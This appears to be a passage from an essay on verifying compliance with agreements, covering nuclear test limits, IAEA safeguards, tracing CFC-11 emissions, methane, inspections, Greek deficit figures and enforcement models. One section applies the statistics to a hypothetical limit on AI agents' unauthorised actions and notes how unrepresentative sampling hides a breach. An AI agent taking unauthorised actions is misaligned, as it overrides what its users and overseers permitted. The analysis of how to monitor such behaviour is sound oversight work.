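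Hafemeister believes that the administration politicised the 1987 finding to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban, and van der Vink and Paine give a similar account. All three were involved in the debate, and the administration's motives are harder to establish than the geology. Under the treaty's original terms, each side was to give the other the yields of two explosions for each geologically distinct testing area once the treaty was ratified. The United States delayed ratification because of doubts about verification, and so went without data that would have reduced those doubts.

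### Working backwards from a bomb

Nixon's government chose a limit of 150 kilotons largely to suit its weapons programme. Parties can instead start from the harm they want to prevent and work out what their test has to detect. The American negotiator Paul Nitze similarly defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond to it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses three numbers for this.

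- A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.
- A *timeliness goal* is how soon the agency aims to detect a diversion. It depends on how long the material would take to turn into a weapon, and ranges from one month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.
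- A *detection probability* is the chance that inspectors will notice if a significant quantity is missing. The agency has traditionally aimed for 90 per cent where it wants high assurance and 20 per cent where it can accept less.

The amount of material inspectors must be able to detect, the required chance of detecting its removal and the timeliness goal together determine how much work they must do. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. To remove 8 kilograms, a country would have to empty four of them. Inspectors who open 44 containers at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 20 per cent chance, they need to open only six. If the timeliness goal is one month, they have to repeat the check every month, or use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched the containers since the last visit.

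Critics say the significant quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from an earlier report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and about 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If the critics are right, a country could remove enough material for a bomb while staying well below the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

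Lowering the official figure would not be enough, however. In the store, inspectors would have to detect the loss of a single container, and to have a 90 per cent chance of doing so they would have to open 90 of the 100. The problem is worse in a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, where inspectors compare what went in with what came out. To catch a loss of 8 kilograms 90 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard error of that comparison can't exceed 2.7 kilograms. For a loss of 1 kilogram, it can't exceed 0.34 kilograms. If the agency lowered the official figure without making its measurements more precise, it would catch a 1-kilogram loss only about 10 per cent of the time.

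The IAEA doesn't depend on this arithmetic alone. It says that since 2001 it has put more emphasis on "State as a whole" considerations when planning inspections. This may reveal a weapons programme that no single stocktake would, but it also requires more judgment, so other countries may find the agency's conclusions harder to check.

### One unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks

The same methods can test a promise about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or booking travel with little supervision. Suppose several developers promise that their agents will take no more than 1 unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks, and assume for now that the parties can count such actions reliably.

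One approach is to make each developer show that it is within the limit. If the true rate of unauthorised actions is *p* per task, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* tasks without an unauthorised action, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). If there are none in 30,000 tasks, the bound is about 1 in 10,000, which is the limit.

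This test is hard to pass. A developer whose event rate is half the limit would complete 30,000 tasks without an event only 22 per cent of the time, and even one at a tenth of the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. The test rarely misses a violation, but a failure is poor evidence of a breach.

The parties could instead presume compliance until the count is too high to attribute to chance. In 100,000 tasks, a developer exactly at the limit will average 10 unauthorised actions, and a developer at twice the limit will average 20. Actual counts vary around these averages, following the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. If 16 or more events count as a breach, a developer at the limit is wrongly accused about 5 per cent of the time, and a developer at twice the limit is caught about 84 per cent of the time. A higher threshold would lower both rates.

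| Tasks observed | Events needed for a finding of breach | Chance of accusing a developer at the limit | Chance of catching a developer at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11 | 42% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 19 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 200,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

Doubling the number of tasks from 100,000 reduces both kinds of error, which moving the line alone cannot do. The balance between the two errors also affects how much care a developer has reason to take.

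The share of accusations that are false depends on how common violations are as well as on the test, so it can be far higher than 5 per cent even when the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Suppose one developer in 20 is at twice the limit and the rest are exactly at it. If the test finds a breach at 16 or more events, slightly more than half of all accusations would be false. The real share should be lower, because most developers would probably be below the limit. Repeating the test every year also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer that stayed exactly at the limit for ten years would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

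These figures assume that events are independent, which may well be wrong for software. Thousands of copies of an agent can share a fault, so one bad update might cause the same unauthorised action many times. If events always came in groups of five, parties using the 16-event line would accuse a developer at the limit 14 per cent of the time and catch one at twice the limit only 57 per cent of the time. The parties could count each fault once, but they would then have less data and need a new limit for faults.

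The observed tasks must also resemble the agents' real work. Suppose unauthorised actions happen 5 times per 10,000 tasks when an agent has an administrator's password, and never otherwise. If 40 per cent of real tasks involve such access, the developer's true rate is 2 per 10,000, which is twice the limit. If only 20 per cent of the observed tasks involve it, the developer will appear to be at the limit, and the chance of detecting the breach falls from 84 per cent to 5 per cent. Like the error in the Nevada formula, this bias would remain however many tasks the parties observed. A random sample of real tasks would avoid it, provided that the developer doesn't choose the sample.

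The limit should be lower than the level at which serious harm begins, because the test catches few developers who are only slightly over the limit. If that level is 2 unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks, a limit of 2 would be too high, but a limit of 1 would leave enough margin for the test to detect a rate of 2. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly warned against setting a limit on nuclear tests just below the yields at which small violations would matter most. It also described a phased approach, in which the two countries would start with a limit they could already monitor well and lower it as their instruments and experience improved. AI developers could do the same as they collected more data.

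### Catastrophes are too rare to count

Testing a limit by counting events does not work when even one event would be intolerable. Suppose each developer promises to keep its risk of causing a catastrophe below 1 per cent a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show that a developer was within this limit. Its systems would be completely replaced many times in that period, so data from the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones. Pooling data from ten developers would cut the wait to 30 years, but the result would measure their average risk and could hide one reckless company.

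A presumption of compliance works no better. If the parties treat one catastrophe in five years as a breach, a developer exactly at the limit has only about a 5 per cent chance of being found in breach. But a developer with ten times the permitted risk has a 59 per cent chance of getting through the five years without a catastrophe, and the parties cannot find it in breach until a catastrophe has happened.

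## Letting each party check the others

A party that supplies its own readings can pass a statistical test by reporting lower numbers than it measured. The other parties therefore want evidence that depends as little as possible on that party's word. The table starts with the kinds that depend on it least.

| Evidence | What it can show | Cost | How a party can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Large objects and activity in the open | Billions of dollars for a government's own satellites, far less for commercial images | Roofs, camouflage, and work timed to avoid satellites |
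| Measurement of the shared environment | The total everyone releases, and sometimes the region it came from | About $0.5 million to $2.4 million per air-monitoring station over five years | Releasing pollution where no station is downwind |
| Partners' own records | Goods or money that passed between parties | Little, if the records already exist | Smuggling, false labels, or dealing only at home |
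| Inspection | What is inside a particular building | Staff, travel and the host's secrets | Delaying or refusing entry, or moving the evidence |
| Audited self-report | Whether reported figures match the underlying accounts | Auditors, and access to the accounts | Leaving items out of the accounts, or putting pressure on the auditor |
| Bare self-report | What the party is willing to state | Almost nothing | Reporting a false number |

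### Remote observation

Arms-control negotiators call a government's own satellites, radars and other monitoring equipment its *national technical means*. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defence, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's technical means or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. Neither had to admit foreign inspectors. This monitoring worked well for something as large as the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it couldn't determine how many warheads a missile carried.

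Concealment can work when a country has made no such promise. In May 1998 India surprised American intelligence by testing nuclear weapons in the Rajasthan desert. Its engineers had done much of the work at night and hidden equipment when they expected satellites overhead.

A government that detects a violation from space may hesitate to prove it, because publishing the images would reveal how good its satellites are. Commercial satellites have eased this problem, since smaller countries and private researchers can buy images they are free to publish. Parties can also agree to make compliance easier to observe. Under the START treaty, each side left scrapped bombers in the open so that the other's satellites could photograph them.

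### How scientists caught the CFC-11 makers

Wind carries evidence of pollution abroad, as seismic waves did for Soviet nuclear tests. CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, therefore agreed to end CFC-11 production worldwide by 2010. Governments report their own production, and from 2006 the reported total was close to zero.

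Scientists can check that total against measurements of the air. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 of the world's CFC-11 each year. In 2016 the air held about 230 parts per trillion, so without any emissions the level would have fallen by about 4 parts a year, but it was falling by only about 1. Emissions were replacing the other 3. Each part per trillion amounts to roughly 23,000 tonnes, so emissions must have been about 70,000 tonnes a year.

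Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, made this calculation with more detailed models. Emissions held steady at about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, then averaged 67,000 in 2014–16, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

This did not prove that anyone was making CFC-11, because old foam still leaks it. But if the reported production figures were right, the share of the gas in old products that escapes each year would have had to double in 15 years. Emissions in the United States had been falling, even though it should have been among the first countries to demolish buildings containing the foam.

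Changes in high-altitude winds were harder to rule out. They can slow the destruction of CFC-11, and simulations suggested that they might explain up to half of the apparent increase. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and in the simulations this happened only when northern emissions rose. After 2012, CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii had also begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

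Locating the source of the CFC emissions required monitoring stations closer to it. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues combined readings from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma with weather data to simulate the paths of pollution plumes. In 2019 they reported that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

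Chinese inspectors searched for illegal producers in 2018 and 2019 and found only small amounts, far too little to explain the measurements. But global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, and emissions from eastern China returned to their old level. The 2018 paper may not explain the whole fall. Eastern China's emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did, so some factories may have stopped before the paper came out.

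### What the stations missed

About five years passed before the increase in CFC-11 emissions was published. Nobody has established where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from. The stations also measure only what escapes into the air, and most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam. Estimates of how much remains in the foam range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, and it will leak out for decades. So the parties know roughly how much illegal gas reached the air but not how much the factories made.

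NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* quotes a 2020 report by government ozone researchers that found poor network coverage in most of Africa, all of South America, and much of Asia and eastern Europe. A producer in one of these regions might have gone unnoticed for longer, or its emissions might have added to the global total without anyone locating it.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting* (2025) estimates that a station that eventually analyses the air every two hours would cost $1.1 million to $2.4 million over its first five years. A station where staff fill a flask each day and send it to a laboratory would cost $0.5 million to $1.4 million. Ten new stations of both types would cost $10 million to $25 million, including management, which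 is little for a treaty with nearly 200 parties.

It is harder to find a willing host with trained staff, reliable electricity and a tall enough tower. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026), scientists had picked ten locations and held talks with five countries by July 2026. Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam had expressed interest in pursuing the idea, but India and Saudi Arabia had not yet done so.

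A country that refuses to host a station can sometimes still be monitored from neighbouring countries. The two stations that exposed eastern China were in South Korea and Japan, and China had no say in whether they operated. But a station covers only the area within about 500 to 1,000 kilometres, so neighbours can't monitor the interior of a very large country.

### The attribution problem

CFC-11 was a fairly easy case. It has no natural source and almost all new production was illegal, so an unexplained rise meant that somebody had probably broken the agreement. With many other promises, the parties can measure their combined result well but not any one party's share, which is the *attribution problem*.

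HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires its members to destroy it as far as practicable. Based on air measurements, global emissions in 2023 were 14,200 tonnes, give or take about 700. According to the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), this is 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes more than countries reported, or five to ten times the reported amount. But all the regional estimates together account for only 43 per cent of the global total.

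Eastern China seems to account for most of the HFC-23 emissions that scientists have traced. McKenna and Pike (2025), in *Nations Still Emit Banned Climate Pollutant HFC-23 at High Levels. Now What?*, report on a study that attributed 40 per cent of global emissions to the region. The rest could come from factories that destroy less HFC-23 than they report, or from an unidentified source. How to address the gap was among the more contentious questions at the parties' November 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

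The Global Methane Pledge makes attribution even harder because no country has its own share of the target to meet. The United States and the European Union launched it in 2021, and more than 150 countries have joined. They promise voluntary action towards jointly cutting human-caused methane emissions by at least 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030.

The concentration of methane in the air is easy to measure, but converting it into emissions is less precise. The concentration averaged 1,948 parts per billion in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Greenhouse gases hit record highs in 2025, locking in further global warming* (2026), compared with 1,889 in 2020. Chemical reactions and soils remove about 11 per cent of the methane each year, and replacing that takes about 590 million tonnes of emissions. The rise of about 6 parts per billion since 2024 adds about 16 million tonnes. If the removal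 rate is wrong by 5 per cent, the emissions estimate is wrong by about 30 million tonnes.

Suppose a country emitting 10 million tonnes of methane a year delivers the full 30 per cent cut. The 3 million tonnes it saves are a tenth of that error, so nobody could find its contribution in the global figure, or notice if it had done nothing. The concentration could also rise even if every member did its part, because about a third of methane comes from natural sources such as wetlands, and China, India and Russia had not joined the pledge by 2025.

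Satellites help with the biggest leaks. Europe's TROPOMI instrument scans most of the world every day and can detect plumes of several tonnes an hour. Commercial satellites that focus on one site can detect leaks of about 100 kilograms an hour and can often identify the gas well or landfill responsible. But these instruments generally need sunlight and a clear sky. They can miss an operator who vents gas for an hour between passes, and they are poor at measuring thin, scattered emissions from cattle and rice fields.

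MethaneSAT, a satellite built to measure total emissions from oil and gas regions, would have filled part of the gap, but its operators lost contact with it in June 2025 after 15 months in orbit. Detection also doesn't guarantee a repair. The UN Environment Programme, which alerts governments and companies to large plumes, reported in October 2025 that 12 per cent of its alerts had received a response, up from 1 per cent a year earlier.

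With this evidence, outsiders can show that a particular gas field is leaking, but they usually can't show whether a country has cut its methane by 30 per cent. A pledge would be easier to check if each member had its own limit on methane from oil, gas and coal, which produce the large plumes, and made separate promises about actions on farms.

### Partners' own records

Both sides of a transaction keep records. If one country's customs office records 500 tonnes of a refrigerant leaving for a neighbour and the neighbour records only 320 arriving, the 180-tonne difference needs an explanation. It may be innocent, such as a ship still at sea on 31 December or a cargo that went on to a third country. But the comparison is easy to make, and a cheating country can't defeat it by falsifying only its own records.

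This check can fail if the buyer and seller both profit from a false record, or if smugglers mislabel the cargo. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (2026) describes two proposals from July 2026 for stronger import and export licensing to combat illegal trade, one from African governments and the other from a group including Canada and the European Union. Neither would do much about goods sold within one country. A foam maker who bought CFC-11 from a domestic factory would leave no trace in another country's customs data.

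### Inspection and managed access

Inspectors can go where satellites and customs officers can't, but they may learn more than the agreement requires. In 1999, a few weeks after the United States bombed Iraq, American newspapers began to report, citing officials, that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had been hiding things from the inspectors for years, but its complaint that some of them were spies had some basis.

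Inspectors need enough access to detect serious violations, but the more they see, the more a rival may learn about how to copy a weapon or where to aim its own. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal the violations that matter while harming the host country less than the agreement benefits it. For some weapons there may be no such level, even if both sides would gladly accept the limit itself.

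*Managed access* makes such a level easier to find. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the agreement, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to ask. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sets out how this works in a "challenge inspection", where one member asks inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances and their residues, so that the inspectors don't learn a company's recipes.

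The host can also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a plant has 40 rooms and uses four of them for banned work. Inspectors who pick 10 at random have a 70 per cent chance of entering at least one of the four, even though they see only a quarter of the rooms.

Nuclear inspectors used a similar method under New START. The host put covers over the objects on top of a missile, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes without seeing the warheads' design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

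Some questions, such as whether a sealed container holds a real warhead, require a measurement that is itself secret. American and Russian experts worked with the IAEA from 1996 to 2002 on devices that would take the measurement, keep the data hidden and show only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, but the host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

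Managed access still gives a host ways to stall. In a challenge inspection, the host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they reach the country, although the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. The procedure went untested for more than 25 years because no member requested a challenge inspection.

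A party can also withdraw access altogether. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

### Greece's deficit

The European Union can't measure a government's deficit from outside, so it relies on each government's figures and has Eurostat, its statistics office, check them. In April 2009 Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0 per cent of GDP, and Eurostat accepted the figure. On 21 October, shortly after electing a new government, Greece raised it to 7.7 per cent and raised its forecast for the 2009 deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent.

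False accounting caused only part of the jump in the forecast. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributes it partly to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year. But later figures for 2009 were even worse. In November 2010 Eurostat raised its estimate of the deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 per cent of GDP (MNI, 2010). The estimate of government debt rose to 126.8 per cent, from 115.4 per cent in a draft budget a month earlier (Hardouvelis and Monokroussos, *Fiscal data revisions*, 2010).

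The first figures were already above the EU's 3 per cent limit, so they hid only the size of the breach. That size still mattered a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently Greece had to act.

Eurostat had already found widespread misreporting by Greece in 2004, and had since visited Athens ten times and published formal doubts about the Greek figures five times. According to the European Commission, the Greek statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry, and officials sometimes passed on figures by telephone with no written record. A Commission annex describes an earlier case in which the state budget and DEKA, a state holding company, recorded payments between them differently, which made the deficit look smaller. Comparing both sides' records exposed the error, as it does in trade.

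Eurostat lacked the power to audit. It could question the statisticians, but it had almost no authority over the ministries and hospitals that supplied their data. The rules assumed that governments would cooperate in good faith, and the Commission admitted that "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation". One unresolved item was the amount that Greek hospitals owed their suppliers. The suppliers presumably knew this amount, so their records could have provided an independent check.

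In July 2010 the EU gave Eurostat the power to examine the sources behind a country's statistics, and to make special visits where it had clearly identified serious risks or problems (European Commission, *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010*, 2011). That October, Eurostat left Greece out of its regular release while it checked the underlying public accounts with the Greek Court of Auditors (Eurostat, 2010). It accepted the revised figures in November. Since 2011 the EU has also been able to investigate euro-area governments suspected of misreporting their deficit or debt, and to fine them up to 0.2 per cent of GDP. In 2015 it fined Spain €18.9 million over false health-spending figures from the region of Valencia.

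These powers make false reporting riskier, but they don't protect officials who report honestly. Andreas Georgiou, who took over the Greek statistics office in 2010, sent Eurostat the figures it accepted that November. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures without the prior approval of his office's board.

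## Responding to a missed target

Reliable figures can show that a party missed its target, but often not why. If its partners always accept bad luck as an excuse, careless parties will use it too, but if they never do, they will sometimes punish a party that did everything it promised.

### Price wars without cheats

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced too much, or only that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods, which cuts everyone's profits, and then go back to restricting output.

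A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the firms set the trigger and the length of the price war correctly, cheating is unprofitable, so no firm does it. Price wars still break out when demand is weak. Every firm then knows that the others have kept their word, but joins the price war anyway. If the firms ignored low prices because they trusted one another, overproducing would carry no risk and some of them would start doing it.

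The cartel's best plan also restricts output less than a monopoly would. It gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter. By the same reasoning, parties that can measure a target only roughly should probably make it a little less ambitious than the best joint plan.

Green and Porter assume that the cartel can't single out a suspect, so a price war hurts every member. International agreements often have a separate measurement for each party, which may let the others withhold benefits only from the party that missed its target. That party could still be punished for bad luck.

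### How much temptation a threat can deter

A simplified version shows how measurement errors weaken a threat. An agreement is worth 1 per period to each party, a finding of breach ends it for good, and a benefit next period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit now. Let *q* be the chance of a false alarm in each period and *p* the chance of catching a cheat. The agreement's value *V* to a party that always complies is this period's benefit plus the discounted value of carrying on:

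V = 1 + 0.9(1 − q)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − q))

Cheating for one period brings an extra gain *g* but raises the chance of losing the agreement from *q* to *p*. In today's terms that loss is 0.9*V*, so cheating doesn't pay if

g ≤ 0.9(p − q)V

With perfect detection, *V* is 10 and the threat deters any gain up to 9. The earlier test of AI agents, which counted 16 or more unauthorised actions as a breach, had a *p* of 84 per cent and a *q* of 5 per cent. At those rates, *V* is 6.9 and the threat deters gains only up to about 5. False alarms alone reduce the agreement's value to a compliant party by almost a third.

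| Line for a finding of breach | False alarm | Cheat caught | Value of the agreement | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 0% | 100% | 10 | 9 |
| 11 events in 100,000 tasks | 42% | 99% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 16 events in 100,000 tasks | 5% | 84% | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 18 events in 100,000 tasks | 1.4% | 70% | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| 19 events in 100,000 tasks | 0.7% | 62% | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 29 events in 200,000 tasks | 3.4% | 97% | 7.7 | 6.5 |

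The strictest threshold catches nearly all cheating but deters it the least. False alarms would soon end the agreement even if no party cheated, so a party has little to lose by cheating.

The parties often don't need to end the agreement for good. If the temptation is only 2, suspending the agreement for four periods after each finding at the 16-event line is enough, and the agreement is worth 8.7. Moving the line to 19 events and suspending for five periods is also enough, and the agreement is then worth 9.7. The longer suspension does better because it is imposed less often and so penalizes fewer innocent parties.

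This fits later work on the cartel model. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the best arrangements use only two levels of output. In a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that punishing more often but less severely generally wastes value, because punishing a wider range of outcomes is a less accurate way to separate good behaviour from bad. Real parties may still prefer mild penalties, since they can't be sure of *p* and *q* and a harsh penalty imposed by mistake could destroy the agreement.

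### Asking for an explanation

Many scholars of international law doubt that punishment matters much. They think governments mostly miss their targets because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to comply, or because of social and economic changes they can't control. On this "managerial" view, partners should treat a miss as a shared problem and respond with consultation, technical help and money. They should also publish more information, because a party that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Retaliation is costly, often hurts parties that complied, and may set off more retaliation.

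An explanation is most useful when the partners can check it. If Ohio claimed that rain caused a high phosphorus load, it could support the claim with river-flow records and evidence of what its farmers did. A minister's assurance would add little, because a careless government could give the same assurance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that the managerial view underrates enforcement. In one of their cases, oil pollution from tankers, international rules from 1954 to 1978 limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. A port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about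 $20,000 a day.

The threat of detention clearly helped, but the new rule also replaced a limit on discharges, which happen far out at sea, with a requirement that inspectors could check in port. The case therefore supports better detection as much as tougher penalties. In the formula, a higher *p* and a tougher penalty both allow a threat to deter a stronger temptation.

### Escape clauses

An *escape clause* excuses a miss if a shock the parties named in advance has occurred. It risks excusing cheats too. If half of the false alarms at the 16-event line came from such shocks, a clause would reduce *q* from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Even if it also excused some cheats and lowered *p* from 84 to 80 per cent, the largest gain deterred would rise from 4.9 to 5.7. The clause would weaken deterrence only if it lowered *p* below about 69 per cent. The parties should therefore choose shocks a party can't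 cause or exaggerate, and have someone else confirm them.

EU law has treated a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP as exceptional in two situations. One is a severe downturn, in which GDP shrinks, or grows very slowly for a long time. Official statistics can largely settle whether this has happened. The other is an unusual event outside the government's control that has a major effect on its finances, and whether an event qualifies is more open to dispute.

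The clause that lets EU members exceed their net expenditure paths to pay for defence works more like a renegotiated target than an excuse for bad luck, because governments decide how much to spend on defence, even though they didn't choose the threat from Russia. By November 2026, 19 members had activated it, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*. That is up from 16 a year earlier.

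### Fines that governments don't impose

Penalties under the EU's deficit rules escalate from a warning to a fine. The European Commission recommends each step, and the Council of member governments decides whether to take it.

In November 2003 the European Commission asked the Council to find that France and Germany had not done enough to cut their deficits. The proposals failed to win the required majority, and the Council instead put both procedures on hold, relying on promises from the two governments. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled that arrangement, because the Council could suspend a procedure only in situations listed in the rules and couldn't rewrite its recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court could not annul the failed vote, since a vote without a majority produces no decision. Governments could still block enforcement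 by not voting for it, and in 2005 they loosened the rules.

The 2011 reforms made fines easier to impose, and in July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action. Portugal faced a fine of about €359 million, or 0.2 per cent of its GDP. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) found no severe downturn or unusual event that would excuse Portugal, and noted that the fine was too small to prevent the country from correcting its deficit. The Council cancelled the fine anyway, citing Portugal's earlier budget cuts and its new promises, including an extra adjustment of 0.25 per cent of GDP in 2017. Spain paid nothing either, and both countries received new deadlines. DW quoted the economic affairs commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, as saying that the public would not have understood "even symbolic" sanctions.

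Renegotiating after a miss can make sense if the target has become unreachable, but it weakens the threat if parties come to expect it. In the example with the 16-event line, if partners forgave half of all findings regardless of cause, *p* and *q* would both halve and the largest gain deterred would fall from 4.9 to 2.9. An escape clause works better because it mainly forgives parties that missed the target through bad luck.

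The EU has been willing to fine governments for false data. It fined Spain in 2015, and the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) fined Austria €26.82 million because officials in Salzburg had been seriously negligent over misreported debt. Fault is easier to establish for false data than for a high deficit, because bad luck can push up a deficit but does not readily excuse a failure to check the accounts.

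Governments may also treat one another leniently because they expect to need the same treatment. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders set penalties in trade agreements high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can break the rules when political pressure at home is strong.

The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares EU members' budgets with four numerical rules and ignores the legal exceptions. From 1998 to 2021, average compliance was slightly above 50 per cent. Sweden, Denmark and a few others complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal did so a third of the time or less. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 per cent of members met the deficit and debt rules, largely because an economic boom had made their budgets look healthier than they were.

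Tolerating small misses also had a drawback. After 2011 the EU treated a shortfall of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP against two of its fiscal rules as broadly compliant, and the average shortfall among countries that fell short moved towards 0.5 per cent. Governments seem to have treated the margin for error as extra room to spend. Parties can discourage this by testing the total over several years, so that small excesses in the same direction add up.

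Deficits might have been larger without the rules, so these figures don't show that the rules had no effect. Bruegel says that the EU has never imposed meaningful sanctions but cites some evidence that the procedure encourages governments to keep deficits below 3 per cent. Compliance with the deficit rule improved in 2011–13, when most members were under the procedure or a rescue programme, even though the economy was weak. Financial markets were also pressing governments to cut deficits, so it is hard to say how much the procedure contributed.

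Since 2024, the Council has been able to fine a country up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months until its government acts, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. Small, repeated fines may be easier to impose than one large fine, but Moscovici's remark suggests that size was not the main obstacle. In November 2026 the Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had not taken effective action, a finding that could lead to the suspension of some EU funding. The Council can fine only countries that use the euro, so it cannot fine Hungary. It can fine Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, but it is unclear whether it will.

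### Making up the shortfall, or leaving

Under a *make-up obligation*, a party that misses its target must do more in the next period. This avoids much of the argument about why the party missed, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over time and a party that cheats only postpones its duties. The Kyoto Protocol added a 30 per cent surcharge, so a country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much in 2008–12 would lose 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the following period. It would also lose the right to sell allowances until it was back in compliance.

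A country can avoid a formal finding that it missed its target by leaving the agreement, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had promised to keep its 2008–12 emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it, a gap far too large to blame on measurement error. It could still have complied by buying allowances, but in December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of meeting the target at about C$14 billion and announced that Canada would withdraw instead. The protocol let any member leave with a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended, and nobody ever formally judged Canada's five-year total.

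The surcharge was a weak threat even before Canada left. It reduced a country's allowance for the next period, but Canada had already said it would not accept a target for that period. A country that did accept one could try to negotiate a looser target to offset the surcharge.

If a penalty would hurt a party more than leaving the agreement, the party can leave instead. Parties can make leaving less attractive by requiring notice longer than the target period, keeping existing debts in force after withdrawal, or reserving valuable benefits for members. But if leaving is too hard, cautious governments may refuse to join.

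### Starting small

Frankel doubts that governments will accept strong sanctions at the start. He recommends beginning with a small commitment, an "epsilon", that requires each country to give up little sovereignty and offers only a small gain. If governments keep it, they build track records and may then trust one another enough to accept larger commitments or formal penalties. Because conditions are uncertain, a government may lose from the agreement in a bad year, but it is less tempted to abandon a small commitment.

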